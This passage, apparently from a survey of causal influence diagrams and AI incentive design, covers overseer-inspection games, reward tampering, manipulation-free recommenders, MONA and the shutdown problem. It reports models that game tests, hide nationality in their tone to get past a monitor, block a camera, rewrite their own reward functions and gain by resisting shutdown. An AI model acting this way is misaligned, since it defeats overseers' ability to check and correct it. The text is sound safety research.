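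*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a more general way to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. It extends the statistical methods that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from test answers to also estimate tendencies such as risk aversion. Including these tendencies improved predictions of how well models would perform, which supports the idea behind GD that ability alone does not explain performance.

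Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined both a model's behaviour and its internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

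The researchers then trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The maps reconstructed from activity before the model began to reason were about 75% accurate. They usually placed the model and its goal close to the right squares, but often got walls wrong. Averaged across the conditions, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Many failures may therefore reflect a poor map rather than weak pursuit of the goal, although some of these matches could be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. The researchers also altered the model's activity at a single layer, at the points where the probe had read the map, but the model's behaviour did not change. They have therefore not shown that the model acts on the map they reconstructed.

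One of their experiments comes close to the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed, though it was not designed for that purpose. In some grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. The model's behaviour therefore adapted without retraining when the consequences of fetching the key changed, but the adaptation was incomplete. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting.

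## Handling several agents in one diagram

A single-agent diagram treats everyone else as part of the environment. This works if the others would behave the same way whatever policy the agent followed, but not if they adapt to it. For example, how often an overseer checks a worker's output and how often the worker cheats each depend on the other.

A *multi-agent influence diagram* (MAID) puts all the agents in one graph. Koller and Milch assigned each decision and utility node to a particular agent in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003). Analysts usually draw each agent's nodes in a different colour. Every agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes. Since one agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by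 changing only its own.

Suppose the worker and the overseer choose at the same time, with these payoffs:

| | Overseer inspects | Overseer doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Worker cheats | worker −3, overseer −1 | worker 2, overseer −4 |
| Worker is honest | worker 0, overseer −1 | worker 0, overseer 0 |

The MAID has two decisions with no arrow between them, and each decision has an arrow into both utility nodes. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so both sides have to randomise. If the overseer always inspects, the worker will be honest, but then the overseer would rather not inspect, and the worker would go back to cheating.

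If the overseer inspects with probability $i$, the worker gets $2(1-i) - 3i = 2 - 5i$ on average from cheating and 0 from honesty. The worker is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so $i = 0.4$. If the worker cheats with probability $c$, the overseer loses 1 by inspecting and $4c$ on average by not inspecting. These must also be equal for the overseer to randomise, so $c = 0.25$. Each agent's probability therefore depends on the other agent's payoffs.

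### Which policies matter to which

In Koller and Milch's terms, a decision $D$ *strategically relies* on another decision $D'$ if the best rule for $D$ can depend on the rule for $D'$. Their graphical criterion for this is *s-reachability*. The analyst adds a new parent $\Pi_{D'}$ to $D'$, standing for its decision rule, and checks whether

$$\Pi_{D'} \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \{D\} \cup \mathbf{Pa}^D.$$

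Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is again what the agent observes, but $\mathbf{U}^D$ now contains only that agent's own utility nodes downstream of $D$. This criterion is sound and complete, like the single-decision criteria for incentives.

In the inspection game, each decision relies on the other. If the worker can see whether an inspector is present before deciding, the worker no longer needs to know the overseer's policy, so an analyst can solve the worker's decision first. The worker's best policy is to be honest when watched and cheat otherwise. The overseer then loses 1 by inspecting and 4 by not inspecting, so the overseer always inspects.

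An agent may need to know another agent's policy even when it can see that agent's choice. In a standard example from economics, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees the degree but not the worker's temperament. The system needs to know the worker's policy because a degree is evidence of hard work only if hard-working people are more likely to get one. In the graph, the degree is a collider between the worker's policy and temperament, so observing it opens the path between them.

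Koller and Milch use these dependencies to split a game into groups of decisions that rely on one another in a loop. They start with a group that relies on no decisions outside it, find an equilibrium for it, and fix its policies, which turns its decisions into chance nodes. Then they move on to the next group. If no agent forgets its earlier observations and decisions, the combined policies are an equilibrium of the whole game.

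Solving a game in parts can take far less computation. In one of their examples, landowners on both sides of a new road decide what to build as the road reaches them from the north. Each sees what stands immediately to the north, and cares about what is built to the north, to the south and across the road. With only four landowners, a table of every combination of deterministic policies would need more than $10^{27}$ entries. But the decisions can be grouped into pairs facing each other across the road, and solving these pairs in order took less than an hour and a half for 34 landowners.

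### Subgames and threats

A game can have several Nash equilibria, some of them implausible. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) gives the example of two driverless taxis that choose in turn between an expensive hotel, where guests tip more, and a cheap one next door. Each does worse if both choose the same hotel. In one equilibrium, the second taxi's policy is to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, so the first goes to the cheap one. But a rational agent would not carry out this threat, because if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 3 at the cheap hotel and only 2 at the expensive one.

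To exclude such threats, Hammond and colleagues define a *subgame* of a MAID as a part that an analyst can solve independently. It must include every node whose rule matters to a decision inside it, and every node on a directed path between two of its nodes. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a set of policies that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including any the agents' policies would never reach. In the taxi game, only one of the three equilibria in deterministic policies is subgame perfect.

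Game theorists traditionally draw such games as trees with a branch for every sequence of events, but a tree can hide subgames. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) changes the hiring example so that the firm cares only about the degree, not temperament. The tree still can't be split, because the hiring system has no information about which temperament branch it is on. In the MAID, temperament no longer has an arrow into the firm's utility, so the hiring decision can be solved on its own.

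Subgames don't help when the decisions all rely on one another. The 2021 paper considers two security agencies that each decide whether to launch a cyber-attack. Attacking is no better than holding back if the other agency holds back, but it is better if the other attacks. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but if either agency might attack by mistake, however rarely, the other does better by attacking. A *trembling hand perfect equilibrium* is the limit of equilibria in games where agents make ever rarer mistakes. In this game, the only one is for both agencies to attack.

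### Interventions before and after agents choose policies

In the 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues define a *causal game* as a MAID whose arrows are all causal, which MAIDs don't otherwise require. A *structural causal game* also has a function and a random term for each variable, which lets researchers answer counterfactual questions. A SCIM is a structural causal game with one agent. Adding mechanism nodes, which represent the rules governing the variables, shows which policies would adapt if a rule changed.

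A *pre-policy* intervention is one that the agents know about when they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A *post-policy* intervention is one they don't know about at that point, so their policies stay the same. The distinction does not depend on when events happen during the game.

Suppose the penalty for cheating under inspection rises from 3 to 8. If both sides know this before choosing their policies, the worker is indifferent when $2(1-i) - 8i = 0$, so the inspection rate $i$ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The cheating rate stays at 0.25 because the overseer's payoffs haven't changed. The probability that the worker cheats unseen therefore rises from $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ to $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. If the penalty rises after both sides have chosen their policies, inspection stays at 0.4 and cheating at 0.25. The only immediate effect is that the worker's expected utility falls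 from 0 to −0.5.

Someone who wants less cheating could make inspections cheaper instead. If the cost of an inspection falls from 1 to 0.5 and both sides know it, the cheating rate halves to 0.125 and the inspection rate stays at 0.4.

The overseer could also commit publicly to an inspection rate, which is a pre-policy intervention on the overseer's own decision rule. The worker does best by being honest at any rate above 0.4, so committing to a rate just above 0.4 lowers the overseer's expected cost from 1 to just over 0.4. A higher penalty now helps, because with a penalty of 8 any rate above 0.2 is enough. Whether tougher penalties help therefore depends on whether the overseer can commit, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

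Hammond and colleagues applied the same method to a proposal by the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. Their model has two firms and uses market data from 2013 to 2018. Before the ban, the firms charge new customers £206 and renewing customers £244. After it, one firm charges everyone £288 and the other charges £250, because 28% of customers never switch and the firms profit more from them than from competing for the rest. The average customer is about £29 worse off, although the regulator expected customers to benefit. If a second measure also removes the £38 cost of switching, both firms charge £224 and customers are £20 better off than before the ban. The researchers acknowledge that the model is too simple to show what the real ban would do, but it shows how firms' responses could reverse a rule's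 intended effect.

A causal question about a game may have several answers if the game has several equilibria. In the original hiring example, suppose half of workers are lazy and someone forces the worker to attend university without the firm knowing. The worker's expected utility could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on how the firm was already treating graduates. If the firm knows that everyone has to attend, it hires them all, and the worker's expected utility is 3.5.

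Counterfactuals require further assumptions. Suppose the worker cheated yesterday and wasn't inspected. Would the worker have escaped inspection if both sides had known about the higher penalty? The answer depends on how much yesterday's events reveal about what the overseer would have done under a different policy. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent's random choices under one policy reveal nothing about its choices under another. The overseer's policy would have been different, so the worker's chance of escaping inspection is 0.8, the chance under the new policy. By default, they recompute every policy for the counterfactual world, but they also describe a method that keeps any policy the intervention couldn't have affected.

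### Secrets, forgetting and different beliefs

Sometimes only some agents know about an intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) covers this by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. If only the worker learns of the higher penalty and the overseer keeps inspecting at a rate of 0.4, cheating earns the worker $2(0.6) - 8(0.4) = -2$. The worker then stops cheating, which doesn't happen if both sides know or if neither does.

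Other extensions change what agents remember. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, separate forgetting what one chose from forgetting whether one has chosen at all, which they call *absent-mindedness*. In a well-known example, a driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether the first has gone by. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving on pays 1. A driver who always makes the same choice earns at most 1. One who leaves with probability $\frac{1}{3}$ at each exit earns

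$$\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 4 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

A memoryless reinforcement learning policy is similar, because it applies the same rule at every step. Fox and colleagues show that either kind of forgetting can leave a game with no equilibrium if agents randomise separately at each decision. An equilibrium always exists if each agent can instead randomise once, at the start, over complete plans. Their framework also covers teams whose members can't fully communicate, since a team may "forget" what one member saw.

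Structural causal games normally assume that all agents know the true game. An AI system that wrongly believes it is being tested violates this assumption, and so does an evaluator who is wrong about what the system believes. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) represented agents with conflicting beliefs about one another and showed how to convert such a network into a MAID. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, let agents hold different beliefs about the game and about each other's beliefs, without requiring a common prior. Their running example is an AI agent being evaluated.

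Foxabbott and colleagues prove that the usual equilibria carry over to these games, but think they are often unrealistic. Agents that disagree about which game they are playing have little reason to arrive at policies that fit together. They propose a recursive alternative in which each agent responds to what it expects the others to do, given what it thinks they believe. This seems to suit evaluations better, since the main worry there is that one side has misjudged the other.

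Benthall and Lujan's *structural causal decision models* address a different problem, how to build a large model from smaller ones. They extend SCIMs by adding constraints on an agent's choices and allowing inputs that don't yet have probability distributions, so one model's output can become another's input. In their simplest example, a consumer lives for two periods and decides how much to spend in each. The first period affects the second only through savings, so an analyst can solve the second period for every level of savings and then use the result to solve the first.

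Repeating such a model over time, with a variable for how much the agent discounts the future, gives a *structural causal decision process*. It can represent how an agent forms memories and the resources that remembering takes, whereas standard models of partly observed environments assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. Benthall and Lujan define these processes only for a single agent and leave games to future work.

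### What it costs to compute an equilibrium

Splitting a game helps only if its decisions don't all rely on one another. Fox and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium in a MAID is PPAD-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as finding one in an ordinary two-player game given as a table. Even with the other agents' policies fixed, deciding whether an agent can get more than a given utility is NP-complete for graphs that are close to trees, and harder for other graphs. If agents randomise separately at each decision and may forget, deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time.

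These are worst cases, and the road example shows how much a favourable structure can help. Fox and colleagues advise using MAIDs for problems with few decisions and graphs that are close to trees. An analyst can stay within those limits when modelling one system and its overseer, but probably not when modelling thousands of interacting agents in detail.

### Safety questions

Hammond and colleagues use causal games to model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treating the person and the robot as separate agents even though they share a utility.

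They also show how to express existing definitions of blame and intention as causal games, and suggest extending blame from single actions to policies. If one agent changes its policy and a second agent's only rational response causes harm, the first agent may be partly to blame. Other researchers have since used structural causal games to define deception and to study when an AI system would let a person shut it down.

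The theory of incentives in these diagrams is less developed. The 2023 paper proposes asking whether an agent has a given incentive in any equilibrium, but leaves general results to later work. For now, an analyst can treat the other agents' decisions as chance nodes, as with several decisions by one agent, and apply the existing criteria. If these don't rule out an incentive, the analyst has to calculate whether it exists under the other agents' equilibrium policies, and the answer may differ between equilibria.

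## Removing incentives to tamper with rewards or manipulate users

An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a directed path from the decision through that variable to the utility, so a designer can remove the incentive by breaking the path. One way is to stop the agent from affecting the variable, for example by isolating or encrypting the program that calculates its reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences. They instead change what the agent optimises, so that it could still affect the variable but would gain nothing by doing so.

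### Changing the reward function

In reinforcement learning, an *implemented reward function*, usually a computer program, converts information about the world into the agent's reward. The designers hope it rewards the task they intended. *Reward tampering* means interfering with this process so that the reward no longer reflects how well the agent does that task. An agent could change the function, influence the feedback that trains it, or falsify its inputs.

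The running example in the 2019 paper is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. At time $t$ the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta^{d}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{r}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area}),$$

where each weight $\theta$ is either 1 or −1. By mistake, the weights start out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. The user corrects them if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip either weight by stepping on a particular square.

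The diagram is the usual one for a Markov decision process, with an extra node at each step for the implemented reward function. Each action has an arrow into the next step's reward function, which has an arrow into that step's reward, so the agent may gain by tampering with the reward function. In the grid, a standard agent sets both weights to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

The proposed fix, which Schmidhuber suggested in 2007, is *current-reward-function optimisation*. When the agent makes a plan at time $k$, it judges every future state by the reward function it has at time $k$. Its objective changes from

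$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \theta_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \theta_k).$$

Suppose a plan would put one rock and one diamond in the goal area. Under the starting weights, this outcome is worth $1 - 1 = 0$. If the agent first flipped the diamond weight from $-1$ to $1$, the program would output a reward of 2, but the agent would still value the plan at 0 because it uses the starting weights.

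This creates a new problem, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that plans for this has a reason to preserve its present function, so that its later actions keep serving that function. In the grid, it avoids the switches and the user, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as though its present function would control all its later actions has no such reason. It leaves the switches alone and doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

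An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function won't protect the function from accidents either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this indifference leaves a risk of self-modification. The fix also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues say this assumption would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling. The assumption appears in the diagram as a missing arrow, which an analyst can check.

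### Influencing the feedback

When people's feedback trains the reward function, as in reward modelling, the unwanted path runs from the agent's action through the feedback and the reward function to the reward. An agent indifferent to changes in its reward function wouldn't exploit this path, but it also couldn't prepare for corrections it had good reason to expect.

Everitt and colleagues consider two designs that let the agent plan for corrections. In one, *direct learning*, feedback is only evidence about the preferences that determine the reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is an example. Every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

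An agent might still cause harm by interrogating someone forcefully to find out what they want. The designer must also specify how preferences produce feedback, because nobody observes the true preferences directly. Designers commonly assume that people act roughly rationally, but this may not hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

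In the other design, the agent pursues a *counterfactual reward function*, the one that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the weights to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The designer doesn't have to specify how preferences produce feedback, but the agent must predict what people would have done in a situation that never happened. It may also ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made in that situation. Both designs can require a lot of computation.

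### Falsifying the inputs

A reward function that hasn't been tampered with can still give the wrong reward if it receives wrong information. A self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with them and walks to the goal area.

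To represent tampering with the reward function's observations, the analyst adds a node for the relationship between the world and what the reward function observes. The unwanted path runs from the action through this relationship and the observation to the reward. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens also deprives the agent of information it may need, a deterrent that is absent when they use separate cameras.

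One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions. In principle, the reward function could then give reward only while the agent followed a policy known to do the task honestly. But a designer who could specify that policy might as well program it directly.

A more practical proposal, from Hibbard in 2012, calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. This only works if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads only the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Planning as if the current model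 will stay in use removes the agent's incentive to change the model, but the agent's beliefs can still be hard to interpret.

Everitt and colleagues show that these designs can be combined, but leave practical algorithms and tests to later work. The designs also don't help if the reward function described the task poorly from the start.

### Delicate variables

It is especially hard to write a reward function for how someone's political opinions ought to develop. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a variable *delicate* if it is both *subtle* (hard to specify a reward for) and *manipulable* (deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm). A variable can be subtle because nobody can rank its values, or because using it in a reward would be illegal, as with the market price of an asset.

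A *path-specific objective* gives the agent no credit for effects that run through delicate variables. Let $\mathbf{Z}$ be those variables, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy for later steps. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}.$$

This is the utility if the agent takes action $a$ but the delicate variables develop as they would have under $\bar a$. The agent can still observe and adapt to changes in these variables, but it has no incentive to cause them.

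The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts, and a short route earns 10 but a person is blocking it. A standard agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. If the person's position is delicate, the agent evaluates the short route as though the person were still there, so it takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

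Designers have to choose the values that the delicate variables take in the calculation. They can simulate a trusted policy, apply a rule for how the variables normally change, or hold the variables at their present values. Each option removes the incentive as long as the chosen values don't depend on the agent's action. Evaluating future outcomes with the current reward function is an example of holding a delicate variable fixed.

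Removing the incentive makes the system safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. For example, some software makes users type a project's name before deleting it, which protects against accidents but not against someone who wants to delete it. Path-specific objectives suit similar situations, where only deliberate influence is dangerous.

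### The redesigned recommender

The earlier numerical example shows what happens when the recommender is rewarded, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. Expected clicks were $0.3 + 0.4 \cdot O - 0.1 \cdot D$, where $D = 1$ for a polarising post and $O = 1$ for a polarised user. The new reward replaces $O$ with the user's original opinion $O_0$, which the post can't affect:

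| Post | Old reward | New reward if $O_0 = 0$ | New reward if $O_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| polarising | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The polarising post now scores 0.1 lower than the alternative whatever the user originally thought, because only its direct effect counts. For a user who starts out neutral, this halves the platform's clicks, from 0.6 to 0.3.

This assumes that the click predictor leaves out the effect of posts on opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered individually, which excludes the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. That wouldn't be enough in this example, because a single post changes the user's opinion before the click.

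Stability matters here too. Suppose users slightly liked polarising posts, making the direct effect $+0.1$ instead of $-0.1$. For a neutral user, the new reward would be 0.4 for the polarising post and 0.3 for the neutral one. The recommender would still polarise the user, even though the new reward doesn't count the change in opinion.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* shows the same limitation in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike designed in 2020. The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful, which favours networks that make their users more predictable.

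The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the platform. When choosing which networks to copy, they calculated each network's score as though the network had not changed its users' preferences. They tested all three ways of setting the preferences, running the simulation for 2,000 steps with each of 100 random seeds. All three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or changing how loyalty developed, and none added more than 15% to training time. Setting the preferences by simulating a random recommender worked marginally better than the other two methods.

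Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more drift, because they showed users the same topics more often.

### MONA

A recommender that changes someone's opinions today to get clicks next month is following a plan with several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans by crediting early actions for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step $i$, the agent learns to maximise

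$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. The researchers tested the method in three environments.

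In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

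The second environment involved loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. It scored higher than was possible without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed the stated nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

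The monitor didn't cause the hidden code. The ordinary model still encoded nationality in its tone when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality.

The third environment was a grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into the hole, and lost 0.01 per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a block entering the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in a single block, as intended.

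MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, and the hack returned. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

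Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. It would lose nothing if the overseer's approval perfectly reflected the long-term value of each action, but no real overseer can judge that perfectly. MONA probably wouldn't have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts at first took for a mistake, because an overseer wouldn't have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

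Causal influence diagrams play a small part in the paper, and its experiments don't rely on them. One figure compares the diagrams for MONA and ordinary training, and one theorem applies the path criterion from *Agent Incentives* to them. With ordinary training, an agent choosing an action may have an incentive to control every later state and reward. With MONA, it can have such an incentive only for the current state, reward and approval. The theorem is worded as if the agent has these incentives, although the criterion shows only that they are possible. Its claim that MONA removes the incentives to control later states and rewards is sound. MONA's diagram also shows that the agent may still gain by misleading whoever gives approval.

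### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers have since found many examples of reward hacking in deployed or nearly deployed models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the setup of a task, though they rejected such cheating when asked about it. MIRI's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026) describes agents that wrote answers to specific tests into their code, attacked the tests themselves and reasoned openly about fooling the grader. It also found that exploits had come to involve more steps. The newest models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

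The 2019 diagrams anticipated some of this. If a coding agent can edit the tests that determine its reward, a path runs from its actions through the tests to the reward, like the path through the weights in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Grading the code with a copy of the tests saved before the agent started would break that path. This is a simple version of judging outcomes by the current reward function. Schmidhuber had already encountered the problem in 2007.

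Causal influence diagrams are less useful when an agent writes the tests' expected answers into its code. The code affects the reward through the test results, and the designers want the agent to use that path by writing code that works. The diagram's arrows are the same whether the code works or only contains the expected answers. Everitt and colleagues excluded this kind of "gaming" from their analysis of tampering.

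Penalties for detected hacks leave a similar gap. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that these penalties stopped the hacks a monitor caught, but models still learned the ones it missed. This fits the argument for MONA, which doesn't require the overseer to recognise a hack.

The diagrams also don't predict how often models will tamper. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and co-authors in which language models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in fewer than 1% of trials and under artificial conditions. The researchers then tried two standard remedies to train the behaviour away, but neither eliminated it.

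Surprisingly, hacking can also affect behaviour outside the task that rewarded it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools, but scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) cites later evidence that hacking learned in one environment can lead to broader misalignment. A diagram of the programming task gives no reason to expect such effects, because it covers only what that task rewards.

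Sometimes it is unclear whether a model has cheated. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without saying so. When Hoang added a definition of ability that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, it didn't use the program in any of five attempts. The available actions were the same in both versions, so an analyst could draw the same path through the chess program each time. To decide whether to remove that path, the analyst would need to know what the tester intended.

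### How would people change without the system?

A path-specific objective compares an action with what would otherwise have happened to the user, so the designer needs some account of how preferences change naturally. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the choice of comparison conceals value judgements. The alternative to a recommender could be a random feed, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and users might become more polarised under some of these. Assuming that opinions would stay fixed avoids the need to forecast them, but it treats every change as a departure from normal, including learning from the news.

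The forecast does not have to be accurate to remove the incentive, because any baseline that is independent of the agent's action will remove it. But a bad baseline makes the recommendations less suited to the actual user. For example, a user who has learned a lot of physics may keep getting posts for beginners if the system holds their knowledge at its original level for too long.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise a harder objection, which is that people have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. He would welcome a recommender gradually changing his taste, and no causal diagram can distinguish this from an unwelcome change. Ashton and Franklin propose telling users how a recommendation might change them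 and asking for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers. They acknowledge that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences instead.

That last possibility gives designers a reason to use both approaches. They could treat meta-preferences as delicate and let the system pursue only changes users have asked for. The system would still need a reliable way to find out what users want, which path-specific objectives don't provide.

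### Is the loss of performance worth it?

The redesigned recommender gets half as many clicks from a neutral user, and the agent fetching ice cream scores 1 instead of 10. Some of this loss is intended, because the original scores included what the agents gained by manipulating users or pushing someone into a river. MONA's programming results show that an agent can even do better work with a lower training score.

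An overseer who rejects every plan they don't understand will also reject some good ones, and a system with no incentive to influence its users may be useless for some purposes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its whole purpose is to change what students know. Designers therefore have to decide which variables are delicate for each application, and *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls this a complicated ethical decision.

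### What counts as manipulation?

Carroll and colleagues organise definitions of manipulation around four properties: whether the system has an incentive to influence someone, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert and whether it is harmful. They think covertness is probably necessary. When people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. Ashton and Franklin disagree. They think people can be manipulated even when they know about it and understand how it works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a position in between, treating covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

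Suppose the recommender labels each polarising post as chosen to change the reader's views. A reader who objects but keeps scrolling has not been manipulated under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but may have been under Ashton and Franklin's. The label doesn't alter the path from the post through the reader's opinion to clicks, so the same redesign would remove the incentive under either definition.

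A designer can remove an incentive to manipulate users without defining manipulation, but can't conclude that the resulting system never manipulates anyone. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model may learn manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet, whether or not later training rewards that behaviour. A diagram that covers only the reward would omit this source of manipulation.

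## Specifying when an agent can be safely shut down

If a redesign fails to remove a harmful incentive, people may still be able to stop the system. But a recommender earns no clicks once it has stopped, so it may gain by preventing people from shutting it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, posed this as a design problem. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, and they took a shutdown button as a simple case. They looked for a utility function under which an agent would:

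1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. have no incentive to prevent a press;
3. have no incentive to cause a press;
4. build new agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise do its normal task.

It is hard to remove both an agent's incentive to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button and its incentive to make them press it. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its task. If it gets 4 for shutting down on request, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 15, it gains by making someone press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Penalties for manipulation don't solve this, because the agent would still gain by finding a kind of manipulation the penalties don't cover.

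*Utility indifference*, a method from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment to remove both incentives. Let $U_N$ be the utility from the normal task and $U_S$ the utility for shutting down. If someone presses the button after the agent takes action $a$, the agent receives $U_S + f(a)$, where

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

The agent then expects the same utility with or without a press, so it acts beforehand as though nobody will press the button.

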